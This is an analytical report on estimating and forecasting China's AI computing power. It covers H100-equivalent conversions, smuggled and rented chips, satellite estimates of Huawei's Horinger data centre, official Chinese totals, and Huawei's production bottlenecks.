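# Forecasting a Rival State's AI Computing Power and What It Can Run

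## What is being estimated, and why can a count of today's chips mislead?

A state's AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity for calculation that its companies, laboratories and government agencies can devote to building and running AI. Governments and researchers use it as one gauge of a rival's strength in AI, partly because it is easier to observe than talent or research ideas. Chips are expensive physical goods that leave traces in company accounts, customs records and satellite images. A snapshot is an estimate of what a state holds or can do at one date. A projection is an estimate of what it will hold or be able to do later, based on rates of change and stated assumptions. Even an accurate snapshot can give a poor idea of where a rival is heading.

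### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Its logic die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold data and feed it to the arithmetic units. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips; Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, while Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

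These chips are used for training, which creates an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions each time somebody uses it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips, which spend weeks adjusting the model's billions of stored values and exchanging results. Inference often depends less on connecting many chips than on how quickly memory can deliver those stored values, so some older or weaker chips remain useful for it. A state can also run a model that it could not have trained, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone with suitable hardware can download and use.

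### The H100-equivalent

Chips vary so much in power that a simple count is a poor measure of AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China has enough compute for frontier AI, citing its 60% share of the world's "mainstream" chips. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, objects that this share includes chips for washing machines and car engines. It estimates that roughly a million of the chips China produces matter for AI.

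Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, define the unit by a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, an 8-bit operation being a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits:

H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

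The conversion factors implied by ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* vary widely. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 and the older Ascend 910B as 0.34. The H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. Some of these factors are estimates. You et al. found published speeds for variants of the 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

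A comparison between two chipmakers can change greatly when their output is measured in computing power instead of chips. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia goes from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Counted in chips, Nvidia's lead shrinks from 5.6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and Nvidia's to 23 million, a lead of about 26 to 1.

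H100e measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed but not its memory. The H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same logic die and so have the same H100e value, yet the US think tank IFP points out that the H200 is better at inference because it has more and faster HBM. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 at serving a finished model, though its H100e value is less than a sixth of the H100's. The gap between current chips also depends on whether arithmetic or memory is compared. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak 4-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second).

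A chip count also leaves out networking. Data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. ChinaTalk notes that a group of eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second from the chips' own memory but exchange only 14.4 between chips. The article compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including a strong core of recent ones in a few large data centres, and the other has about 7 million, most of them weak. It concludes that only the first could train the next frontier models. This thought experiment is not based on measurements, and it may underestimate what weak chips can do in large groups, since Huawei already joins 384 of them into a single fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Still, Epoch AI put the bandwidth of Huawei's links at less than half that of Nvidia's, so the handicap is real, though its size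 is debatable.

Software also determines how much of a chip's rated speed a programmer can get. Epoch AI judges Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, so it expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their H100e value in practice. The unit probably overstates what China's Huawei chips can do and understates what its H20s can do in inference, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

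### Four quantities that people confuse

Even with a common unit, "China's compute" can mean several things, including a flow (the chips a state makes or acquires in a year) and a stock (all the chips it can use at a given time). Their growth rates can differ widely. An estimate by You and colleagues puts Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. If Huawei makes the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026, annual output will rise by two-thirds that year, while the running total since the start of 2024 will more than double, from about 0.7 million to 1.6 million. The widely cited worldwide growth rate of 2.5 times a year, from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, describes the flow of chips sold each quarter. It applies to a stock only if the stock and the flow are growing at the same rate.

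An estimate of a country's chip stock also depends on which chips it counts. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range (the interval the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.8 to 4.8 million. For comparison, Epoch AI credits Google alone with around 5 million. ChinaTalk's total includes about a million H100e in data centres abroad, which Chinese firms use over the internet, and does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Sales data can also overstate the number of chips in use, because some chips wait months for a data centre and, as Epoch AI cautions, some may never reach one.

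A chip count also doesn't show how much work the chips can do, which can be expressed in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Epoch AI calculated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Most of that fortyfold range comes from the length of the text that the model has to handle with each request, so the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the task. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that takes in memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

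The last thing to estimate is the capability of the AI models that a state trains or runs. Capability depends heavily on compute, but also on data and skill, and a government or company with more computing capacity may use it to serve more users instead of training a better model. Capability also does not rise in proportion to compute. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no number of extra chips could improve them much after that.

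### From chips to usable capacity

A simple identity connects the stock of chips to the work they can do:

usable capacity at time t = compute stock × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Utilisation is the share of rated capacity that does useful work. It is never 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some stand idle for lack of power, customers or working software. Utilisation accounts for much of what H100e leaves out. For example, a chip with slow memory achieves low utilisation in inference. Utilisation therefore depends on the task, so the same fleet has different usable capacities for training and inference.

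Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a given amount of compute yields. Estimators set it to 1 in a starting year and let it rise as methods improve. Suppose a state has 1 million H100e and uses 40% of their rated capacity, so they do the work of 400,000 fully used H100e. If researchers then find methods that need a third as many calculations for the same result, the same chips do what 1.2 million fully used H100e would have done with the old methods.

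A forecast can mistakenly count hardware progress twice. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the cost of training a program to classify images at a set level of accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both contributed. The compute stock already reflects better hardware through the H100e value of newer chips, so only the algorithmic part belongs in the last term of the identity.

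A snapshot estimates the stock of chips at one date, usually with a wide margin of error. Utilisation at that date is in principle observable, though outsiders mostly have to assume it. Algorithmic efficiency at that date is 1 by definition. A projection has to forecast all three. Forecasting the stock means adding each year's new chips and subtracting those that fail or retire. Better software and faster links can improve utilisation only up to a ceiling, whereas the stock and algorithmic efficiency can keep multiplying year after year. Over several years, their growth rates come to matter more than the starting count.

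### Two imaginary states

State A holds 1 million H100e and doubles its stock every year. State B holds 10 million and multiplies its stock by 2.5 every year. Algorithms improve threefold a year for both. Utilisation is the same in both states and does not change, so it does not affect the comparison.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's stock (million H100e) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
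| B's stock (million H100e) | 10 | 25 | 62.5 |
| B's stock as a multiple of A's | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| A's usable capacity (A at start = 1) | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| B's usable capacity (A at start = 1) | 10 | 75 | 562.5 |

After two years, A can do 36 times as much as before because it has four times as many chips and better algorithms let each chip do nine times as much work. Over the same period, B's lead in both chips and usable capacity has grown from 10 times to about 15.6 times, since both states gain equally from algorithms. Analysts in B would therefore be right to report both that A is advancing fast and that it is falling further behind, but the ten-to-one chip count from the starting date shows neither trend.

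Heim and Pilz distinguish the access effect, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, from the performance effect, which is the rise in what a given amount of compute can achieve. In the example, A reaches B's starting capacity after about 15 months, but by then B's own capacity has grown roughly thirteenfold. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability will care most about when A gets there, while those worried about who has the strongest models will look at the ratio between the two capacities.

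The estimated gap in usable capacity depends heavily on the assumption that both states gain equally from algorithms, which Heim and Pilz also make for simplicity. To stop that gap from widening, A would need algorithms that improved 3.75-fold a year against B's threefold. It might get some of that improvement by copying published methods, and it could avoid some development work by downloading B's open-weight models. But B's companies may keep their best methods secret, and some advances depend on hardware that A lacks. For example, recent Nvidia chips roughly double their speed by calculating with 4-bit numbers, which older chips without that feature cannot do.

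### Why China is the main case

Almost all the public evidence on a rival state's compute concerns China, and analysts outside China produced most of it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so American policymakers want to know whether the restrictions work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

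Epoch AI and ChinaTalk publish the most detailed open estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has estimated smuggling, and the research firm SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein have estimated Huawei's output. The Chinese government also releases some totals. A reader of ChinaTalk's count cited an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. Converting that figure to H100e requires knowing which number format it is based on.

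The outside estimates are less independent than they appear because some share sources. ChinaTalk takes its conversion factors and many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, which in turn draws on SemiAnalysis and other analysts for its Huawei numbers. Estimates that don't share sources can differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put the number of Huawei AI chips at 200,000, while You and colleagues put it at about 800,000. They suspect that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

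## How much computing power does China have now, and how is it counted?

Analysts outside China can estimate its compute stock by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented, or by working backwards from how much AI people in China use. They can also examine individual data centres in satellite images, or start from the Chinese government's own totals. Most central estimates for the end of 2025 lie between about 1 million and 3 million H100e. Much of that spread comes from differences in which chips analysts count.

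### Adding up the chips

The 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk published in 2026 is a sum of four parts:

| Origin of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign capacity rented over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
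| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies whose filings give clues about their sales in China. Until October 2022 Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000 of them, or 62,000 H100e. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips, and sold roughly 120,000 of each before the US restricted them in October 2023. The H800s add 116,000 H100e and the weaker A800s 38,000. The H20 is the largest entry, at about 1.5 million chips. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but that figure understates their value for inference. AMD's chips add another 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk uses, assumes that Chinese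 customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the controls.

Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chip companies. Nine smaller designers supply the rest, led by Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, with 470,000 chips equal to only 70,500 H100e. The number of chips can be estimated fairly easily from company reports and share prospectuses, but converting it to H100e is harder because some rated speeds are uncertain.

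The other two parts of the sum, smuggled chips and rented capacity, depend much more on guesswork. While ChinaTalk was preparing its estimate, US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China. That case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

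The overall range runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). If the errors in the four parts are independent, this is too wide for a 90% range, because all four are unlikely to be badly off in the same direction. But no such range accounts for a channel that the estimator has missed or misunderstood. ChinaTalk says it is confident that the total is right within an order of magnitude, but would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

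### Working back from use

A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

The demand-side estimate starts with inference. ChinaTalk puts all of China's inference, from chatbots to video recommendations, at 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business use is the largest category, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk based this figure on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Processing those minimum amounts at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour would take about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

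Other categories have even less evidence. ChinaTalk allots 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number in which it has least confidence. It allots only about 1,000 H100e to some 300 million casual users, at roughly 1,000 tokens a day each. At the rate ChinaTalk uses for businesses, those tokens would require more than 15,000 H100e, so the estimate must assume that casual users run models that need much less computing power.

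Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours. ChinaTalk multiplied this by 1.5 because it suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their compute, then scaled it up to cover five large companies, ten middle-sized laboratories, five state or military-linked organisations and some other kinds of model. The result was 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

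Two corrections for utilisation turn this workload into a stock of chips. ChinaTalk assumes that the chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time, and that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data centre:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e installed for inference

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e installed in total

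558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e owned or otherwise available

Dividing by 20% in the last step multiplies the earlier result by five. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible for this figure, based on conversations and on the values others commonly propose. The total is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The 55% figure matters less because its plausible range of 40% to 70% moves the total only between about 3.6 and 2.3 million. Varying both assumptions across their full ranges gives totals from 1.6 to 7.2 million H100e for the same estimate of China's AI use.

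The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e it divides by 20% already includes inference chips that are idle at that moment and training chips that are idle for most of the year. The compute in use is about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. Reaching 2.8 million requires assuming that only about 10% of the stock is in use, the bottom of ChinaTalk's own range.

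The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for 2.8 million specifically, because the demand-side method could have produced almost any number within the supply-side range, depending on a utilisation rate that nobody has measured. The two counts may also cover different chips. More than a third of the supply-side total is rented capacity, whereas the 20% figure is supposed to apply to chips China has bought, and customers are less likely to leave chips idle when they pay by the hour. The agreement does make a tenfold error in either direction less likely, which is roughly the accuracy ChinaTalk claims.

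Low utilisation also makes it harder to forecast with the demand-side method. ChinaTalk calculates that if inference in China grew tenfold during 2026, the country would need about 22 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It doubts that this will happen. But the calculation assumes utilisation stays at 20%, and if most chips really are idle, China could serve much more demand by using them.

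### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates this total both from chips leaving legitimate trade and from chips reaching buyers in China, since every smuggled chip has to do both.

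On the export side, Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and investigative journalism. They add up to about 282,000 H100e, almost 90% of it from two cases. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and another 111,000 comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that apparently imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim only that servers worth about a fifth of the $2.5 billion at issue reached China, though other passages suggest they believe at least half did. Because both numbers are uncertain, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips.

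Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25% of the total, a rate influenced by research on detection of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). In a rough calculation, using the midpoint of the range for both large cases gives about 190,000 H100e of alleged diversion. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what is reported is accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000. Dividing by 25% then raises it to about 600,000. The full model's median is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

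The detection rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 10% to 80%, narrowed to 10% to 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI argues that the rate is fairly high because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier deals. That is reasonable for large operations, but it gives little reason to expect a high rate for small ones that never attract attention.

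To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, so Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year, with higher volumes in the spring and summer of 2025, when the US had stopped sales of the H20. It also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

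Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results from each, giving more weight to the export-side estimate. The average has a narrower range than either estimate alone. This range is probably too narrow, because the estimates partly rely on the same evidence and so their errors are not independent. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

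Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 because it assumes both more chips and more powerful ones. Its total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, since it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100e, but Epoch AI calculates that they came to only 103,000 H100e because about a third were A100s.

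Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on prosecutors or reporters. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records often disagree when officials value goods differently or record a different country of origin, and not every server contains AI chips. But one would expect a gap this large if smuggling through Malaysia were substantial.

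Two later studies suggest that the true figure could be higher. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, tallied diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre must supply its computing equipment with about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.1 for each B200. If SemiAnalysis measures power the same way, its figure equals about 1 million H100e for H100s alone or 1.8 million for B200s alone. That would be well above Epoch AI's median and perhaps above its upper limit, but the SemiAnalysis figure dates from December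 2026 and may include a further year of smuggling.

### Rented chips

Renting chips in foreign data centres has generally been legal under US export controls, and rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

The upper bound is all the computing power that anyone could in principle rent. To estimate it, King began with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't run cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the compute that cloud companies set aside for American frontier laboratories, which left 11 million. Sorting through the remaining smaller owners reduced the total to 9 million. Banks, drug companies, universities and start-ups all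 over the world share that capacity, so China could reach the upper bound only if nobody else rented anything. The lower bound adds up the deals between Chinese companies and cloud providers that journalists and companies have reported.

King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 is higher mainly because it tries to account for unreported deals. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known project, the largest of which is a cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. It then applied a multiplier for undiscovered projects. The multiplier is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that reporters have found every project. About 1 million H100e therefore seems a fair central estimate, though the evidence would also support half or twice as much.

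Rented chips are in some ways more valuable than their share of the total suggests, because many are recent Nvidia models that China cannot buy. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader disagreed, arguing that legal limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because chips exchange data constantly during training but mostly with others in the same data centre, and developers can give instructions from anywhere. Distance would matter if a company tried to join many small rented clusters into one.

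The US can also cut off access to rented chips more easily. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at remote access through data centres in third countries. An estimate of the computing power China could use in a confrontation with the United States should therefore probably exclude rented capacity, but an estimate of what Chinese companies used to build their latest models has to include it.

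### Satellite images of data centres

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite images because the centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually sits outdoors or on the roof. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China.

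The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. They found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. The total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts.

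Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, so the amount actually there has to be estimated separately. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in its directory of data centres, applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area, which reduces the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts. It then excludes one building that had shown no sign of operating, which leaves about 170 megawatts. Satellite images of the other three show cooling fans in motion and, in one case, what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. The moving fans appear as coloured smears because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

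The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking. That is about as much as an H100 needs, but even the 910C has only three-quarters of the H100's rated speed.

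As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of its main sites. But the check is not fully independent, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings. It could show that the figure for Horinger was impossibly high, but not that the sales estimates were wrong.

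Such figures go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Horinger had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest American site. By the end of that month, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100e, which put Horinger at 5.5%.

Satellite images are better at measuring one site than a whole country. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100e, roughly a seventh of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. The rest, if it exists, must be in smaller or undiscovered data centres, in older buildings that don't stand out from above, or in storage. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treat a count of verified Chinese systems from Epoch AI's data as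 a lower bound. They also leave China out of their chart of planned construction because they know too little about its projects.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes figures for the country's AI compute in exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), an article for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports an official total of 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An official speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk gives 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025.

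The conversion to H100e starts from the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI lists Horinger both as 81,000 H100e and as 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, so one H100e is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The H100 performs 16-bit operations at half that rate, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵. The June total then works out as:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 800,000 H100e

If the December figure is also in 16-bit operations, it comes to about 1.6 million H100e. That is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, which lends some support to both figures, since the government presumably has records that outsiders lack. But if the December figure is in 8-bit operations, it comes to only 800,000 H100e, less than half of ChinaTalk's number.

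The format may have changed, since half of 1,590 is 795, almost exactly the total for June. If it did not, China added about 800,000 H100e in six months. That would be a lot, given that Huawei produced an estimated 530,000 in all of 2025 (You and colleagues) and smugglers brought in an estimated 480,000 (Epoch AI). However, chips bought earlier could also have come into service in those months. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had expected China to reach only 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. This evidence is not conclusive, but the government could settle the question by stating the format.

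Chinese computing totals do not all use the same unit. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025, counted in 32-bit operations, which take more work than 16-bit ones. Comparing that target directly with the 788 exaFLOPS for June would wrongly suggest that China had reached more than twice its goal.

Even with the right units, it is unclear which chips the government counts. An official total for China's data centres would normally leave out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It might also miss smuggled chips whose owners don't declare them, and include weak or old chips that outside analysts ignore. Local governments also have reason to report large numbers, since the central government has encouraged them to build ahead of demand.

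### Why the published shares differ

Published estimates of China's share of world AI compute include 5%, 10% and an eighth. All three can be reasonable, because they cover different sets of chips. The table builds up from the narrowest definition to the widest, using the world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025:

| What the estimate includes | Million H100e | Share of 20 million |
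|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought officially | about 1.1 | just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | about 1.8 | 9% |
| ChinaTalk's count of all chips inside China | 1.8 | 9% |
| ChinaTalk's count including rented foreign capacity | 2.8 | 14% |

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented capacity and the output of China's smaller chip designers. The 10% comes from Epoch AI's separate database of customs and production records. A smuggled server can appear in those records if somebody declares it on arrival, as the Malaysian figures suggest has happened. That would help explain why this share is close to the 9% in the table. The database also runs later into 2026, so its world total differs from the 20 million.

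ChinaTalk's figure of an eighth includes all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. Its own numbers give 14%, which is closer to a seventh. This share can't be compared directly with an American one, because the chips that Chinese companies rent mostly belong to American and other foreign companies, and some could be counted on both sides.

Some other published shares look similar but measure something else. In May 2026, King projected that Chinese companies would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States that year, which compares China with one country rather than the world. The Sinolytics article of November 2025 gives China about 15% of world compute and the United States 70%, also citing Epoch AI. The 15% figure predates the ownership data behind the 5% world share, so the difference reflects a change of dataset, not a loss of two-thirds of China's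 share within a few months.

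## How many AI chips will China's factories make?

Chips designed by Chinese companies provide about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China, and Huawei's chips provide more than three-quarters of that half. Forecasts of Chinese production therefore focus on Huawei. Its output depends on whichever component runs short first, which in 2026 is memory.

### Forecasting by bottleneck

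An AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, the step that joins them into one device. Extra supplies of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so analysts work out how many chips each could support and take the lowest number:

finished chips = packaging yield × the lowest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip) and packaging capacity

Logic dies begin as patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many dies. Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. To estimate how many working dies SMIC can supply, analysts multiply the number of wafers it starts each month by the number of dies that fit on a wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work. They also have to account for production time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight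 months to go from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April won't become finished chips until the next year.

HBM supply is harder to estimate, because China's largest memory maker, CXMT, publishes little about it. In the SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) worked from the company's share prospectus. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, so they concluded that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers were going to HBM at the end of that year. They put the yield of working memory dies at 35% and the yield of stacking them at 70%, for a combined yield of about 25%. Doubling the die yield would double CXMT's HBM output without using more wafers, but the stacking yield is already too high to double.

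Packaging, which joins the logic dies to the HBM through thousands of fine connections, can also be the scarcest input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging held back American chip designers in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging lines and HBM became the limit. For Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that packaging and logic keep up with memory. If either falls behind, its forecasts based on Chinese HBM are upper limits.

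### Why Huawei made its new chip smaller

Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with a 137 mm² die. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density.

This helps to explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has only about two-thirds of the computing power of its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI points to yield. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm² and depends much more on SMIC.

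At the defect density in the phone-chip example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer of them would yield about 3.3 times as many good dies. Each smaller chip is less powerful, so the wafer would provide about 2.2 times as much computing power. Both explanations can be right, since a poor manufacturing process is a good reason to choose a small die.

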